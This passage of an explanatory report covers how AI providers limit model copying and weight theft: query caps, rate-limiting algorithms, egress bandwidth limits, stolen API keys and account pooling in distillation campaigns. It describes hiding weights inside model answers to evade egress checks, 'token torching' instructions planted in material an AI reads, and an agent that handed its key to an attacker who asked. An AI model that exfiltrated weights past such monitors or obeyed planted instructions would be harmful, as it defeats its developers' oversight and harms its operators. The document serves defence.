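The provider sets α to roughly the noise it wants when the account has reached a fraction β of the buckets. A very small λ keeps the noise low until then. With the settings in the main experiments (α = 1, β = 0.8 and λ = 0.000001), the noise is about 0.0002 when the account has reached 30% of the buckets, 0.006 at 50%, 0.18 at 70% and 1 at 80%. Classifiers trained on the answers did no better than guessing once the noise reached about 0.5, which happens at 76% of the buckets.

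After 50,000 queries, customers with ordinary tasks had reached fewer than 30% of the buckets. An attacker sending varied photographs reached 80% after about 100,000 queries. On a test with ten kinds of image, B4B lowered an ordinary customer's accuracy from 90.4% to 90.2%. It lowered the accuracy of a copy made with 100,000 queries from 68.1% to 12.0%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A copy made with only 50,000 queries was more accurate, at 35.7%.

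The protection was weaker on other tests. On pictures of clothing, the copy made with 100,000 queries reached 69.6% accuracy, compared with 89.0% without B4B. An attacker can also divide the queries between accounts to keep each one's coverage low. To counter this, B4B alters the coordinates of each account's answers in a different way, so the attacker has to use some queries to work out how the accounts' answers correspond. Two accounts with 50,000 queries each produced a copy with 39.6% accuracy on the ten-image test, somewhat better than a copy made with one account.

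A photo-search company might need to submit images as varied as those of someone copying the encoder, and B4B would then make its answers worse too. But someone who wants to copy only the encoder's ability to recognise shoes would look like an ordinary customer. Adding noise is also harder with written answers, because you can't make a sentence slightly less precise by changing a few decimal places.

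### Setting a cap

Most providers therefore have to choose a number of queries or tokens without knowing how much the answers reveal. Suppose a provider has 10,000 legitimate customers with the following invented pattern of use:

| Queries in a month | Customers who exceed this number |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 |
| 100,000 | 200 |
| 200,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 30 |
| 10 million | 2 |

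The provider sets its cap at the 99th percentile of monthly use, which is 200,000 queries. The cap interrupts 100 legitimate customers, a false alarm rate of only 1%, but those customers make at least a quarter of all queries and are probably among the provider's most valuable.

Now suppose that three attackers each have one account. A cap that made an attack last a year would be a real obstacle, since the copied model might be out of date by the end. The table shows how long each attack takes under the 200,000-query cap, and how low the cap would have to be to make it last a year:

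| Queries the attack needs | Time under the 200,000-query cap | Monthly cap needed to make it last a year | Legitimate customers over that cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Less than a month | 83 | More than 4,000 |
| 100,000 | Less than a month | 8,333 | More than 1,500 |
| 10 million | 50 months | 833,333 | Between 30 and 100 |

The cap can stop the 10-million-query attack while restricting almost no legitimate customers. Only two need that many queries in a month, and the provider can check who they are and raise their limits. A cap low enough to stop the 1,000-query attack would also restrict the 4,000 customers who send more queries than the attacker does.

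The 100,000-query attack is harder to stop. A monthly cap of 99,000 queries would prevent the attacker from finishing in one month and interrupt about 200 legitimate customers, but the attacker could send the remaining 1,000 queries the following month. To delay the attack for a year, the provider would have to interrupt at least 15% of its customers.

Revealing less in each answer can make the cap more useful. For small models, hiding class probabilities can raise the number of queries an attack needs a hundredfold. If the same increase applied here, the 100,000-query attack would need 10 million queries, which would take years under the existing cap.

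### Limiting the bytes that leave a data centre

A query cap does not stop weight theft, so the owner can also limit how much data leaves the building. This defence is promising because a large model's weights take up far more space than most secrets, while its written answers are small. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to roughly 4 gigabytes of text, or 0.2% of a 2-terabyte weight file. A limit on outgoing bytes therefore does little to stop someone from copying the model through its answers.

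In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt argues that a company's best model may produce so little text over its lifetime that the owner could set the total limit near the size of the weights. Prompts, rejected drafts and hidden reasoning can stay inside the data centre. The owner can also compress the answers by running the same weaker model inside and outside the data centre, and sending out only the information the outside copy needs to reconstruct the stronger model's answer. Rinberg and colleagues have since reduced answers to about 3% of their original size by shortening them and then applying this kind of compression.

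Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply prevent theft by anyone who did not physically enter the data centre, and a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful extra defence. The main uncertainty was how much text companies would need to send to customers.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" that the company introduced in May 2025. They restrict the flow of data out of the secure systems that hold its model weights. If unusually heavy traffic suggests a theft, Anthropic's security systems can block it. The company expects eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief who had broken through most of its other defences would still struggle to finish before someone noticed. It says the work also forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems. In February 2026, Anthropic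 still listed these controls among its main protections for "multi-terabyte" weights.

Anthropic gives no figure for the rate, but the time needed to steal a file is easy to calculate:

time = file size in bits / outgoing bits per second

A 2-terabyte file contains 16 trillion bits. The table shows how long it would take to leave at three rates, before and after a thief compresses it to one-sixteenth of its size:

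| Rate available to the thief | Full file | Compressed file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 17 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 12 days |

Compression matters because a thief can accept a file that takes a lot of work to restore. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that attackers could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller with little loss of performance, cutting the time needed for a theft from months to days. Their main experiments used fairly small models, so the exact ratio for a leading model is uncertain. If the owner had a 1% chance of noticing the theft each day, a thief at the lowest rate would have a 16% chance of getting the full file out undetected, and an 89% chance with the compressed file.

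The limit also has to cover all the servers together. A thief who controlled 10,000 of them could take the same 2 terabytes by sending only 200 megabytes from each.

A careful thief would hide the weights inside answers to customers, for example by changing which words the model chooses. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking the answers on a separate server. Language models use random numbers to choose words, so a server that knows the model, the prompt and the starting point for those numbers can predict the answer almost exactly. Any hidden message has to depart from that prediction. The paper estimates that, with this check, stealing a 1-terabyte model through 1 terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

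Small secrets are much harder to protect this way. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) includes attacks that hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token and escaped detection for at least 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need more than 500 trillion tokens to send the 2-terabyte file, but only about 8,500 to send a 256-bit cryptographic key.

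## Building rate limits and quotas on the provider's servers

Once a provider has chosen a unit and a limit, its servers must check each request against the customer's remaining allowance. Most use one of three methods, which differ mainly in how large a burst they allow.

### Windows and buckets

The simplest method is a *fixed window*. The server divides time into windows of equal length, such as one minute, and counts the requests in the current one. It admits a request if the count is below the limit, and resets the count to zero when the next window begins. Google's daily request quotas for Gemini, for example, reset at midnight Pacific time, according to its July 2026 documentation.

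A limit that counts requests in fixed windows allows bursts of up to twice the limit around the boundary between two windows. With a limit of 1,000 requests per minute, a customer can send 1,000 in the last second before 12:01 and another 1,000 in the first second after it, for a total of 2,000 in two seconds. No one-minute period can contain more than 2,000 requests, because it overlaps at most two windows.

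A *sliding window* has no fixed boundary. The server stores the time of every request it admits, and admits a new one only if fewer than L of those times fall within the last W. This is exact but takes more memory. At 8 bytes each, 1,000 stored times for each of a million customers take up 8 gigabytes. A cheaper version keeps only two counts and estimates the rest:

estimate = current count + previous count × (1 − f)

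Here f is the fraction of the current window that has passed. Suppose the limit is 1,000 requests per minute, and a customer sent 800 requests in the previous minute and has sent 300 in the first 15 seconds of this one. The estimate is 300 + 800 × 0.75 = 900, so the server will admit 100 more. But if all 800 came in the last ten seconds of the previous minute, the customer has sent 1,100 requests in the past 60 seconds and is over the limit.

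Google limits spending over a sliding window. In July 2026, customers on its lowest paid tier could spend up to $10 in any ten minutes, and those on its highest tier could spend up to $200.

The third method is the *token bucket*, which Anthropic uses for the Claude API. The "tokens" in the name are units of allowance rather than pieces of text, so "credits" is a clearer word. Each customer has a bucket that holds at most b credits and refills at r credits per second. When a request arrives, the server works out how much time Δt has passed since it last updated the balance B, and adds the new credits:

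B ← min(b, B + r × Δt)

If the balance covers the cost of the request, the server subtracts the cost and admits it. Otherwise it refuses. In any period of length t, the customer starts with at most b credits and gains at most rt, and the balance can never go below zero. The customer can therefore spend at most

b + rt

A limit of 1,000 requests per minute means the refill rate r is 1,000/60, or about 16.7 credits per second. If the bucket holds 1,000 credits, a customer who has been idle can send 2,000 requests in the first minute. If it holds 17, that customer can send at most 1,017.

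| Method, with a limit of 1,000 per minute | Most requests in any minute | Most requests in any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | 2,000 | 1,441,000 |
| Exact sliding window | 1,000 | 1,440,000 |
| Bucket of 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,441,000 |
| Bucket of 17 | 1,017 | 1,440,017 |

The choice matters a great deal if a provider's servers might overload, but it makes hardly any difference against a patient attacker. Anthropic warns customers that a limit of 60 requests per minute may be enforced as one request per second, as does OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*. This has much the same effect as a very small bucket.

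OpenAI also limits how quickly traffic can grow. In December 2026, it advised customers who had reached 1 million input tokens per minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, reaching 10 million tokens per minute takes about an hour and a half.

### Charging for an answer before the model has written it

These methods assume that the server knows what a request costs when it arrives. With a language model it knows the length of the prompt but not the length of the answer. One solution is to reserve credits for the longest answer the customer has allowed and give back the difference afterwards:

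1. At the start, B ← B − (i + m), where i is the number of input tokens and m is the maximum output.
2. At the end, B ← B + (m − o), where o is the number of tokens the model actually wrote.

With this rule a customer can never exceed the limit, but the server may refuse requests that would have fit within it. Suppose a customer has 100,000 output tokens left and sends 50 requests at once, each of which allows up to 8,000 tokens but will use only 500. The server reserves 8,000 tokens for each request, so it accepts 12 and refuses the other 38, although all 50 would have used only 25,000.

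The server can instead count tokens as the model produces them, which lets it start all 50 requests. But if every answer runs to 8,000 tokens, the total is 400,000, and the server must either cut answers off midway or let the customer go far over the limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest American providers, count usage against their limits differently. OpenAI counts each request as the larger of its maximum output and an estimate based on the prompt's length, and advises customers to set the maximum close to what they need. Choosing that maximum is harder with reasoning models, because it must also cover the reasoning text they generate before answering. Anthropic estimates the input and corrects the estimate during the request, counts output as the model generates it, and leaves the customer's maximum out of the count.

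### Retries, batches and agents

Programs usually resend a request that fails. OpenAI counts failed requests towards the per-minute limit, so a program that keeps resending at full speed can lock itself out. Under a similar rule in Google's *Billing*, as it stood in October 2026, some failed requests are free but still use up quota. A program should wait longer after each failure and add a small random delay, so that thousands of programs do not all resend at the same moment. If a program tries a failing request three times, and the software library it uses makes three attempts each time, the server receives nine requests.

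A *batch job* is a collection of requests that a customer submits together and does not need answered immediately. A single Anthropic batch can contain 100,000 requests, so a server that counted only the number of batches would miss nearly all the use. Anthropic limits how many batch requests can wait in the queue, from 200,000 on its lowest standard tier to 500,000 on its highest. OpenAI limits the input tokens in the queue, counting them from submission until the job finishes.

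These limits cap unfinished work, so the total over time can still be very large. If Anthropic cleared a queue of 200,000 requests every hour, the customer could collect 4.8 million answers a day, over three times what a limit of 1,000 requests per minute allows. OpenAI's batch jobs also do not count against its ordinary rate limits. A provider that wants to slow down copying therefore needs a single limit on batch and ordinary requests combined.

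*Agents*, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, typically send the whole history of the task with each call. If the history starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 at each step, 50 calls add up to 3.45 million input tokens, although only 118,000 of them are new. Anthropic's input limit excludes stored text, so if the history is stored, only the new tokens count toward the limit. The number of new tokens is probably also a better measure of what the customer has learned, since the rest of the input is repeated text.

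### Keeping one count across many servers

A large provider has many servers answering requests at once, and they can easily miscount a customer's remaining quota. Suppose an account has one query left and two requests arrive at different servers at the same time. Both servers read a balance of one, admit their requests, and write back zero. The customer has received two queries instead of one, and could have received 50 by sending 50 simultaneous requests.

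The standard remedy is to keep the balance in one shared database that checks it and subtracts from it in a single, uninterruptible step. The second request then finds a balance of zero. But every request has to wait for the database, which may be on another continent.

A faster arrangement is to lend each server a block of credits to use on its own. With a quota of 10,000 queries and 20 servers that each borrow 100 credits at a time, the customer can never exceed the quota, but a server may refuse the customer too early. If one server runs out when there are no more credits to borrow, and the other 19 each hold an untouched block, that server refuses the customer after 8,100 queries, with 1,900 credits unused.

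Many billing systems let the servers admit requests first and add up the cost later. The customer can then overspend by as much as

overspend = rate of spending × delay

OpenAI's *Spend limits* (November 2026 version) warns that a small amount of extra use can get through before a limit takes effect. Google said in October that billing data for Gemini can arrive about ten minutes late, and that long-running batch jobs and agent sessions can also exceed a cap.

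The designer must also decide what a server does when it cannot reach the counter. Refusing every request means that a fault in the counter shuts down the whole service, while admitting every request gives an attacker a reason to overload the counter. Admitting requests is reasonable for a limit that only shares out capacity, where a brief excess does little harm, but not for a lifetime limit on the use of a valuable model or key. A compromise is to give each server a small emergency allowance per account. Twenty servers with an allowance of 50 would admit at most 1,000 extra queries per account during a failure.

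### Limits at several levels

Providers usually apply several limits to the same request: one for the project, one for the organisation, one for the model and sometimes one for the whole service. The server admits the request only if every limit has enough quota left, and it should then deduct usage from all of them or none. If it deducts from the project's quota before finding that the organisation's has run out, the project loses quota for a request that was refused.

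Anthropic's *Rate Limits API* gives an example of a workspace, a subdivision of an organisation's account, that is limited to 1,000 requests per minute within an organisation limited to 4,000. The organisation's limit applies even if its workspaces' limits add up to more.

When models have separate limits, a customer can send more requests by spreading them across several models. On Anthropic's lowest standard tier in November 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 shared a limit of 1,000 requests per minute, so switching between them did not allow more requests. Opus 5 had a separate limit of 1,000 and Opus 5.5 had one of 4,000, so a customer who used all of these models could send 6,000 requests per minute to the Opus family.

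The three companies documented these arrangements in the second half of 2026:

| | Anthropic (25 November) | OpenAI (23 November and 5 December) | Google (27 July and 22 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limits apply to | Organisation; customer can set lower ones for workspaces | Organisation and project | Project |
| Text tokens counted | Input and output separately | Larger of maximum output and estimated length | Mainly input |
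| Provider's monthly spending cap | $500, $1,000 or $200,000, by tier | Set for each organisation | $250, $2,000 or $20,000 and up, by tier |
| Customer can cap spending for | Organisation and most workspaces | Organisation and project | Project |

None of these limits applies to an individual person. OpenAI advises companies that build products on its models to set a cap for each user and manually review anyone who exceeds it.

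Moving a count between levels can also reset it. A Google customer who moves a project to another billing account keeps the project's spending cap, but its recorded spending for the month goes back to zero.

### Stolen API keys

A usage counter that works correctly can still charge the wrong party when someone uses stolen access. Security companies call the use of stolen access to AI models *LLMjacking*. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes a case that Google's researchers investigated, in which an intruder made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. The intruder was supplying Jet Night, a service that sold access to leading models for about $60 a month.

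That is roughly 1,040 calls per minute, at nearly $2 each, so a limit of 1,000 requests per minute would have made almost no difference. Rate limits are more useful against a sudden burst. Shivam, in *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills*, reports that in May 2026 an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service began to slow them down. At Anthropic's highest standard limit of 13,000 per minute, a bucket holding one minute's allowance would have admitted at most 39,000 of them.

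Even a specialist organisation can miss a theft for weeks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, disclosed that an attacker had used one of its keys for three weeks in March. A researcher had put an agent on a public website with a faulty login check that let everyone in, and the attacker asked the agent for its key. The stolen use was worth about $600,000. METR often runs very large tests and was used to seeing rate limit errors, so the extra traffic did not stand out. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill that might have revealed the theft, and at the time METR could not put a spending limit on the key.

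A hard spending limit would have reduced the losses in most of these cases. The table shows roughly what each victim would have lost with a $500 cap that took effect ten minutes late, if the thief spent at a steady rate. It includes the Mexican startup whose Gemini key a thief used in February 2026 and a developer who described a smaller theft on Google's forum in *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*.

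| Victim | Actual charges | Duration | With a $500 cap, ten minutes late | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About $600,000 in free credits | Three weeks | $700 | METR |
| Mexican startup | $82,314 | 48 hours | $790 | Tom's Hardware |
| Developer of an idle prototype | About $6,000 | 40 minutes | $2,000 | *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* |
| Company whose key supplied Jet Night | Nearly $1 million | Under eight hours | $21,000 | Help Net Security |

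In the last case, almost all of the remaining loss comes from the delay. Google added its spending caps in 2026. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that Google told customers they would have to pay for any overspending in those ten minutes.

A $500 cap is well above the startup's usual monthly bill, but it would stop METR's ordinary work. Large customers need a much higher cap, so they will lose more to a thief before it takes effect. Google's limit of $200 in any ten minutes would still have let the startup's thief spend $57,600 in 48 hours, so it can't replace a cap.

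Alerts are weaker than caps because they depend on someone reading them in time. A customer complained in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* that OpenAI's project budgets worked only as alerts. By November 2026, customers could choose to have the service refuse further requests. Alerts can also miss the early stages of a theft. Help Net Security describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts.

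A cap on each key limits the damage from one leak and lets a company stop a single program without stopping the others. Google's keys have no billing settings of their own, so a customer who wants a cap on each key has to put each one in a separate project. Per-key caps do not help against an intruder who can create more keys. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes Google's account of one group that tried to create more keys and of another attacker who kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts to get around rate limits. The company needs a cap at a level above anything the intruder can create, such as the whole organisation.

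Narrow permissions would have prevented one theft, because a key that worked only for Google Maps would have been worthless to the thief. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, the owner of a Brazilian tyre shop's website describes creating a key in 2021 to show Google Maps. Anyone who visited the site could see the key, and it wasn't restricted to particular Google services. When the owner switched on Gemini for another program in late 2025, the old key gained access to it too. In June 2026 the shop, which usually paid about $44 a month, faced charges of about $14,000.

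The developer with the idle prototype had barely used the project since November 2025, so a key that expired after 90 days would have stopped working before the thief found it in April. Under final guidance from NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, the temporary credentials behind single sign-on and some API access should last no more than an hour, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens*. Expiry is less useful when the thief is still inside the victim's systems. METR's attacker had set up a permanent way back into the machine and could probably have collected a new key whenever the old one expired.

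### Attacks that use up a victim's quota

A hard cap also lets an attacker cut off a company's service by making it reach its limit, at least until someone raises the limit or the month ends. In October 2026, CISA and its counterparts in Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint guidance on this problem, *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience*. ExecutiveGov reports that the agencies distinguish two attacks. A *denial-of-tokens* attack uses up an organisation's tokens or triggers its rate limits so that legitimate users cannot get answers. A *denial-of-wallet* attack targets the organisation's budget, for example by making a model repeatedly process its own output.

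Thieves can cause the same damage without intending to. In one case Google's researchers described, an attacker used up a company's quotas to serve the customers of a resale business. Other attackers run up a victim's AI bill deliberately. According to Shivam, the security company CrowdStrike found that this was the most common way of causing damage among the attacks on AI systems it had classified over the past year.

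An attacker may not need a key. In *token torching*, the attacker hides a puzzle or contradictory instructions in material that a company's AI system will read, so that the model writes far more than it should. The security company Bitsight had found plenty of discussion of this on criminal forums but no confirmed case by July 2026, according to IT Brew's *Meet the newest AI security threat*. A cap on requests would do little against it, because a single request can produce a very long answer. A cap on output per request would limit the damage.

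The five agencies recommend dividing AI use into three tiers. Cyber defence and incident response come first and get reserved capacity. Core business work comes next, and routine tasks such as drafting emails are the first to slow down when demand is high. Reserved capacity costs more, but the agencies accept the expense to keep essential work going. They also suggest having a second provider ready and, for critical infrastructure, a way to do the work by hand.

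An organisation can reserve capacity by nesting one limit inside another. For example, one with a limit of 40,000 input tokens per minute could put its public chatbot in a workspace limited to 30,000. Someone flooding the chatbot could not use the other 10,000, which would remain available to the security team.

This protects the team from a shortage of tokens per minute but not from a shared monthly cap. When a Google billing account reaches its cap, Google pauses Gemini for every linked project until the next month. If the account's prepaid balance runs out, all the projects' keys stop working at once. A thief with the key to a forgotten prototype could therefore shut down a company's main product. The company can avoid this by giving the prototype its own low cap or a separate billing account.

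## Applying a limit to people who hold many accounts

A provider's limits apply to the accounts, projects or organisations in its records, and one party can appear there many times. If the limit is L queries per account and someone controls K accounts, that person can make

K × L

queries. *Account pooling* means spreading one party's queries over many accounts so that each stays under its limit. Halving L achieves nothing if the attacker can easily double K.

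In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese AI developers of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average is

16,000,000 / 24,000 ≈ 670

exchanges per account. Anthropic does not say how long the accounts were active. Spread over a single month, 670 exchanges would be about 22 a day, which one person could easily send in the course of ordinary work.

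Anthropic would have needed a lifetime cap of about 330 exchanges per account to halve the total, assuming the same accounts were used evenly. At least 4,000 of the 10,000 invented customers in the earlier example of setting a cap would reach that limit in about ten days.

The average also combines campaigns with very different numbers of exchanges per account. Moonshot AI, one of the three companies, allegedly used only hundreds of accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges, or at least 3,400 per account. The remaining accounts averaged fewer than 600.

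### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Google published the first detailed disclosure on 12 February. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign that used over 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which Google normally shows users only as a summary. The range of questions suggested that the attacker wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning. It doesn't name the attacker or say how many accounts were involved, but it reports extraction attempts by private companies and researchers worldwide.

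On the same day, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the US House of Representatives about Chinese companies that reached its models through unauthorised resellers and "third-party routers", according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Anthropic's accusations followed on 23 February:

| Company accused | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted | Evidence Anthropic cites |
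|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for training another model, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
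| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's product plans |

MiniMax allegedly made about four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek less than 1%. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are still two and a half times the 59,000 queries used to create the s1 reasoning model. At 670 exchanges per account, an attacker could repeat the s1 experiment with about 90 accounts.

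Anthropic watched the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. It says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the developers allegedly bought access from resellers. These resellers run networks of fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's API and on cloud platforms, and replace each account that a provider bans. One such network, the one with more than 20,000 accounts mentioned earlier, mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The average of 670 exchanges per account includes only those Anthropic attributed to the three developers, so some accounts may have been much busier.

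A White House memo took up the accusation in April, referring to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. In June Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who wrote the memo, accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* (2026).

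The most detailed government account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September. The three agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and described distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy.

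The agencies also described how the companies allegedly got around usage limits. Resellers known as "transfer stations" offered access at a fraction of the official price and hid where the requests came from. Central routing systems sent requests through whichever APIs, cloud providers or other intermediaries had quota left, and switched automatically when a provider blocked one route. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), StepFun allegedly pooled employee accounts and balanced the load among them.

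In some of these pools, teams of developers shared premium subscriptions. A subscriber pays a flat monthly fee, and the provider can set a generous limit because most people use only part of it. Suppose a subscription allows 100 requests an hour. Someone who works eight hours a day can send at most 800 requests a day, but a pool that runs day and night can send 2,400 for the same fee. The provider loses money on the subscription even though nobody has exceeded the hourly limit.

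Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* and SecureWorld report the warning signs that the agencies want providers to look for. Most of them also fit some innocent customers:

| Warning sign | Innocent customer who might show it |
|---|---|
| Use around the clock, with no idle periods | A company whose software monitors its equipment |
| A new subscription that reaches its maximum almost immediately | A programmer moving existing work from another provider |
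| Many accounts with similar registration or payment details | A university department |
| Many accounts that behave in a coordinated way | A class doing the same assignment |
| Sudden changes in identifying metadata | Someone travelling, or using a privacy service |
| One subscription with the traffic of a large business | A programmer running several agents at once |

A provider can combine these signs statistically. The agencies also recommend that it alter the answers it gives to suspected copiers. They urge model developers, cloud platforms and intermediaries to share what they see, because a campaign that uses all three may look small to each one.

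### How the accused responded

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's progress in AI. PC Gamer reported that the embassy had dismissed the April memo as "pure slander".

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object that these companies allegedly used false accounts and breached the providers' terms of service. Critics have pointed out that the American companies trained their models on other people's work without permission. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how their own conduct differed and received no reply.

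Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence because the providers hold the logs. Anthropic said it had high confidence in its attributions and that other companies had corroborated some of them. The agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, and SecureWorld notes that they offered no direct evidence of state direction.

Some of their dates are also hard to reconcile. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek later updated both models, which may explain part of the discrepancy. The evidence that large-scale pooling took place is much stronger than the evidence about how much it contributed to any particular Chinese model.

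### Making another account expensive

An attacker who needs N queries under a lifetime cap of L has to obtain N/L accounts. If each costs c, the total is

cost = c × N / L

A provider can therefore raise the attacker's costs by making accounts more expensive as well as by lowering the cap. With 24,000 accounts, a price of $1 each comes to $24,000, which is trivial for an AI company. At $100 each, the total is $2.4 million, a noticeable expense beside the $5.6 million that DeepSeek quoted for training V3. (The agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.)

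**Verified identity** raises c by requiring a passport, a company registration or another document that is hard to duplicate. Help Net Security reports that the agencies recommend stronger checks, and Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudsters most often exploited. But checking individuals would not stop a firm whose employees sign up with their own real documents. A firm with 1,000 willing employees could make 13 million queries if each made only 13,000. The provider would have to identify the employer and apply one limit to the whole firm.

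**Payment checks** can connect accounts that look separate. Anthropic found shared payment methods among the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. A provider could apply one limit to all accounts that pay with the same card, but an attacker can avoid this by getting more cards or paying a reseller that already has them.

**Deposits** make the attacker tie up money in every account. A refundable deposit of $100 on each of 24,000 accounts would lock up $2.4 million, but at 5% annual interest that would cost the attacker only $120,000 a year. The deposit becomes a serious deterrent only if the provider often catches the accounts and keeps the money. A provider that can keep deposits also has a financial reason to accuse innocent customers.

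**Low starting limits** work best when the provider bans fraudulent accounts quickly. Suppose a new account may make 50 queries a day for its first 30 days and 1,000 a day after that. If the provider bans every fraudulent account after 30 days, each can make at most 1,500 queries, and an attacker would need about 8,700 accounts to make 13 million. If new accounts could make 1,000 queries a day from the start, the attacker would need only 434. But if the provider doesn't detect the accounts, the attacker can open them a month early and wait for the higher limit.

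**Contracts with cloud resellers** are necessary because even perfect identity checks by one company cannot stop a customer from getting five allowances by buying access directly, through two cloud platforms and through two other intermediaries. A contract could require each reseller to verify its customers and give the model's developer the same code for the same customer every time. The developer could then add up that customer's use across all the resellers without learning the customer's name. The agencies want companies to share such information, but SecureWorld observes that they do not say who should organise it or what legal protection the companies would have.

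### The cost to privacy and to newcomers

These checks attach a person's legal identity to a record of everything they ask. People discuss illnesses, legal problems and unpublished work with language models, and people other than the provider may eventually read the record. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve its chat logs, including conversations that users had deleted. The law firm Loeb & Loeb notes in *Defending Human Agency in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) that the order affected people who did not know about the lawsuit.

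The checks are also hardest on customers with the least history. A two-person startup may have no financial records to show, and a student may have no credit card. Under the starting limit above, a startup whose new product made 500 queries a day would have to wait a month to serve its customers properly, while an established reseller with thousands of old accounts would not have to wait. A provider can reduce this harm by letting newcomers choose between waiting, paying a deposit and proving who they are, although an attacker will then choose whichever is easiest.

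### Counting a person's uses without tracking them

Cryptographers have found ways for a provider to check someone's identity once, give them a credential that allows n uses, and later verify each use without learning whose it is.

A simple version would give each customer n anonymous single-use tokens. Privacy Pass, the existing internet standard for such tokens, is not designed to limit individuals. The slides for the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* explain that a server cannot tell whether N tokens came from one client or N different clients. The issuer could separately count the tokens it hands out, but it would then have to take part every time someone needed another token.

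*n-time anonymous authentication* lets the user generate all n tokens from one credential. It relies on a *pseudorandom function* (PRF), which turns a secret s and an input i into an output that looks random to anyone who does not know s. The same s and i always give the same output. For each request the user calculates a serial number

S = PRFₛ(i), with 1 ≤ i ≤ n

and sends it with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the issuer signed s, that i is between 1 and n, and that S is the correct result. The server accepts S if the proof is valid and nobody has used that serial number before.

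If n is 3, the user can produce three serial numbers that look unrelated. For a fourth request, the user has to reuse 1, 2 or 3, which repeats an earlier serial number. The server detects the repeat without linking the first three requests to the same person.

Camenisch, Hohenberger and colleagues (2006), in *How to Win the Clone Wars*, built an efficient scheme of this kind that renews the allowance in every time period. They had in mind uses such as sensors in cars, which should report road conditions without revealing where each car has been. The user first proves their identity to the issuer, who signs s and the user's secret key without seeing either. To make request number i in period t, with i running from 0 to n − 1, the user sends two values:

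S = fₛ(0, t, i)

E = pk × fₛ(1, t, i)ᴿ

Here f is the pseudorandom function, pk is the user's public key, and R is a random number that the server picks for each request. The second value hides pk as long as the user never reuses i within the period. If the user does, the server gets a second value E′ made with a different number R′, and can divide one by the other to remove pk:

fₛ(1, t, i) = (E / E′)^(1/(R − R′))

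It then divides E by fₛ(1, t, i)ᴿ to get pk, which identifies the cheat. Honest users stay anonymous even if the issuer and the servers collude.

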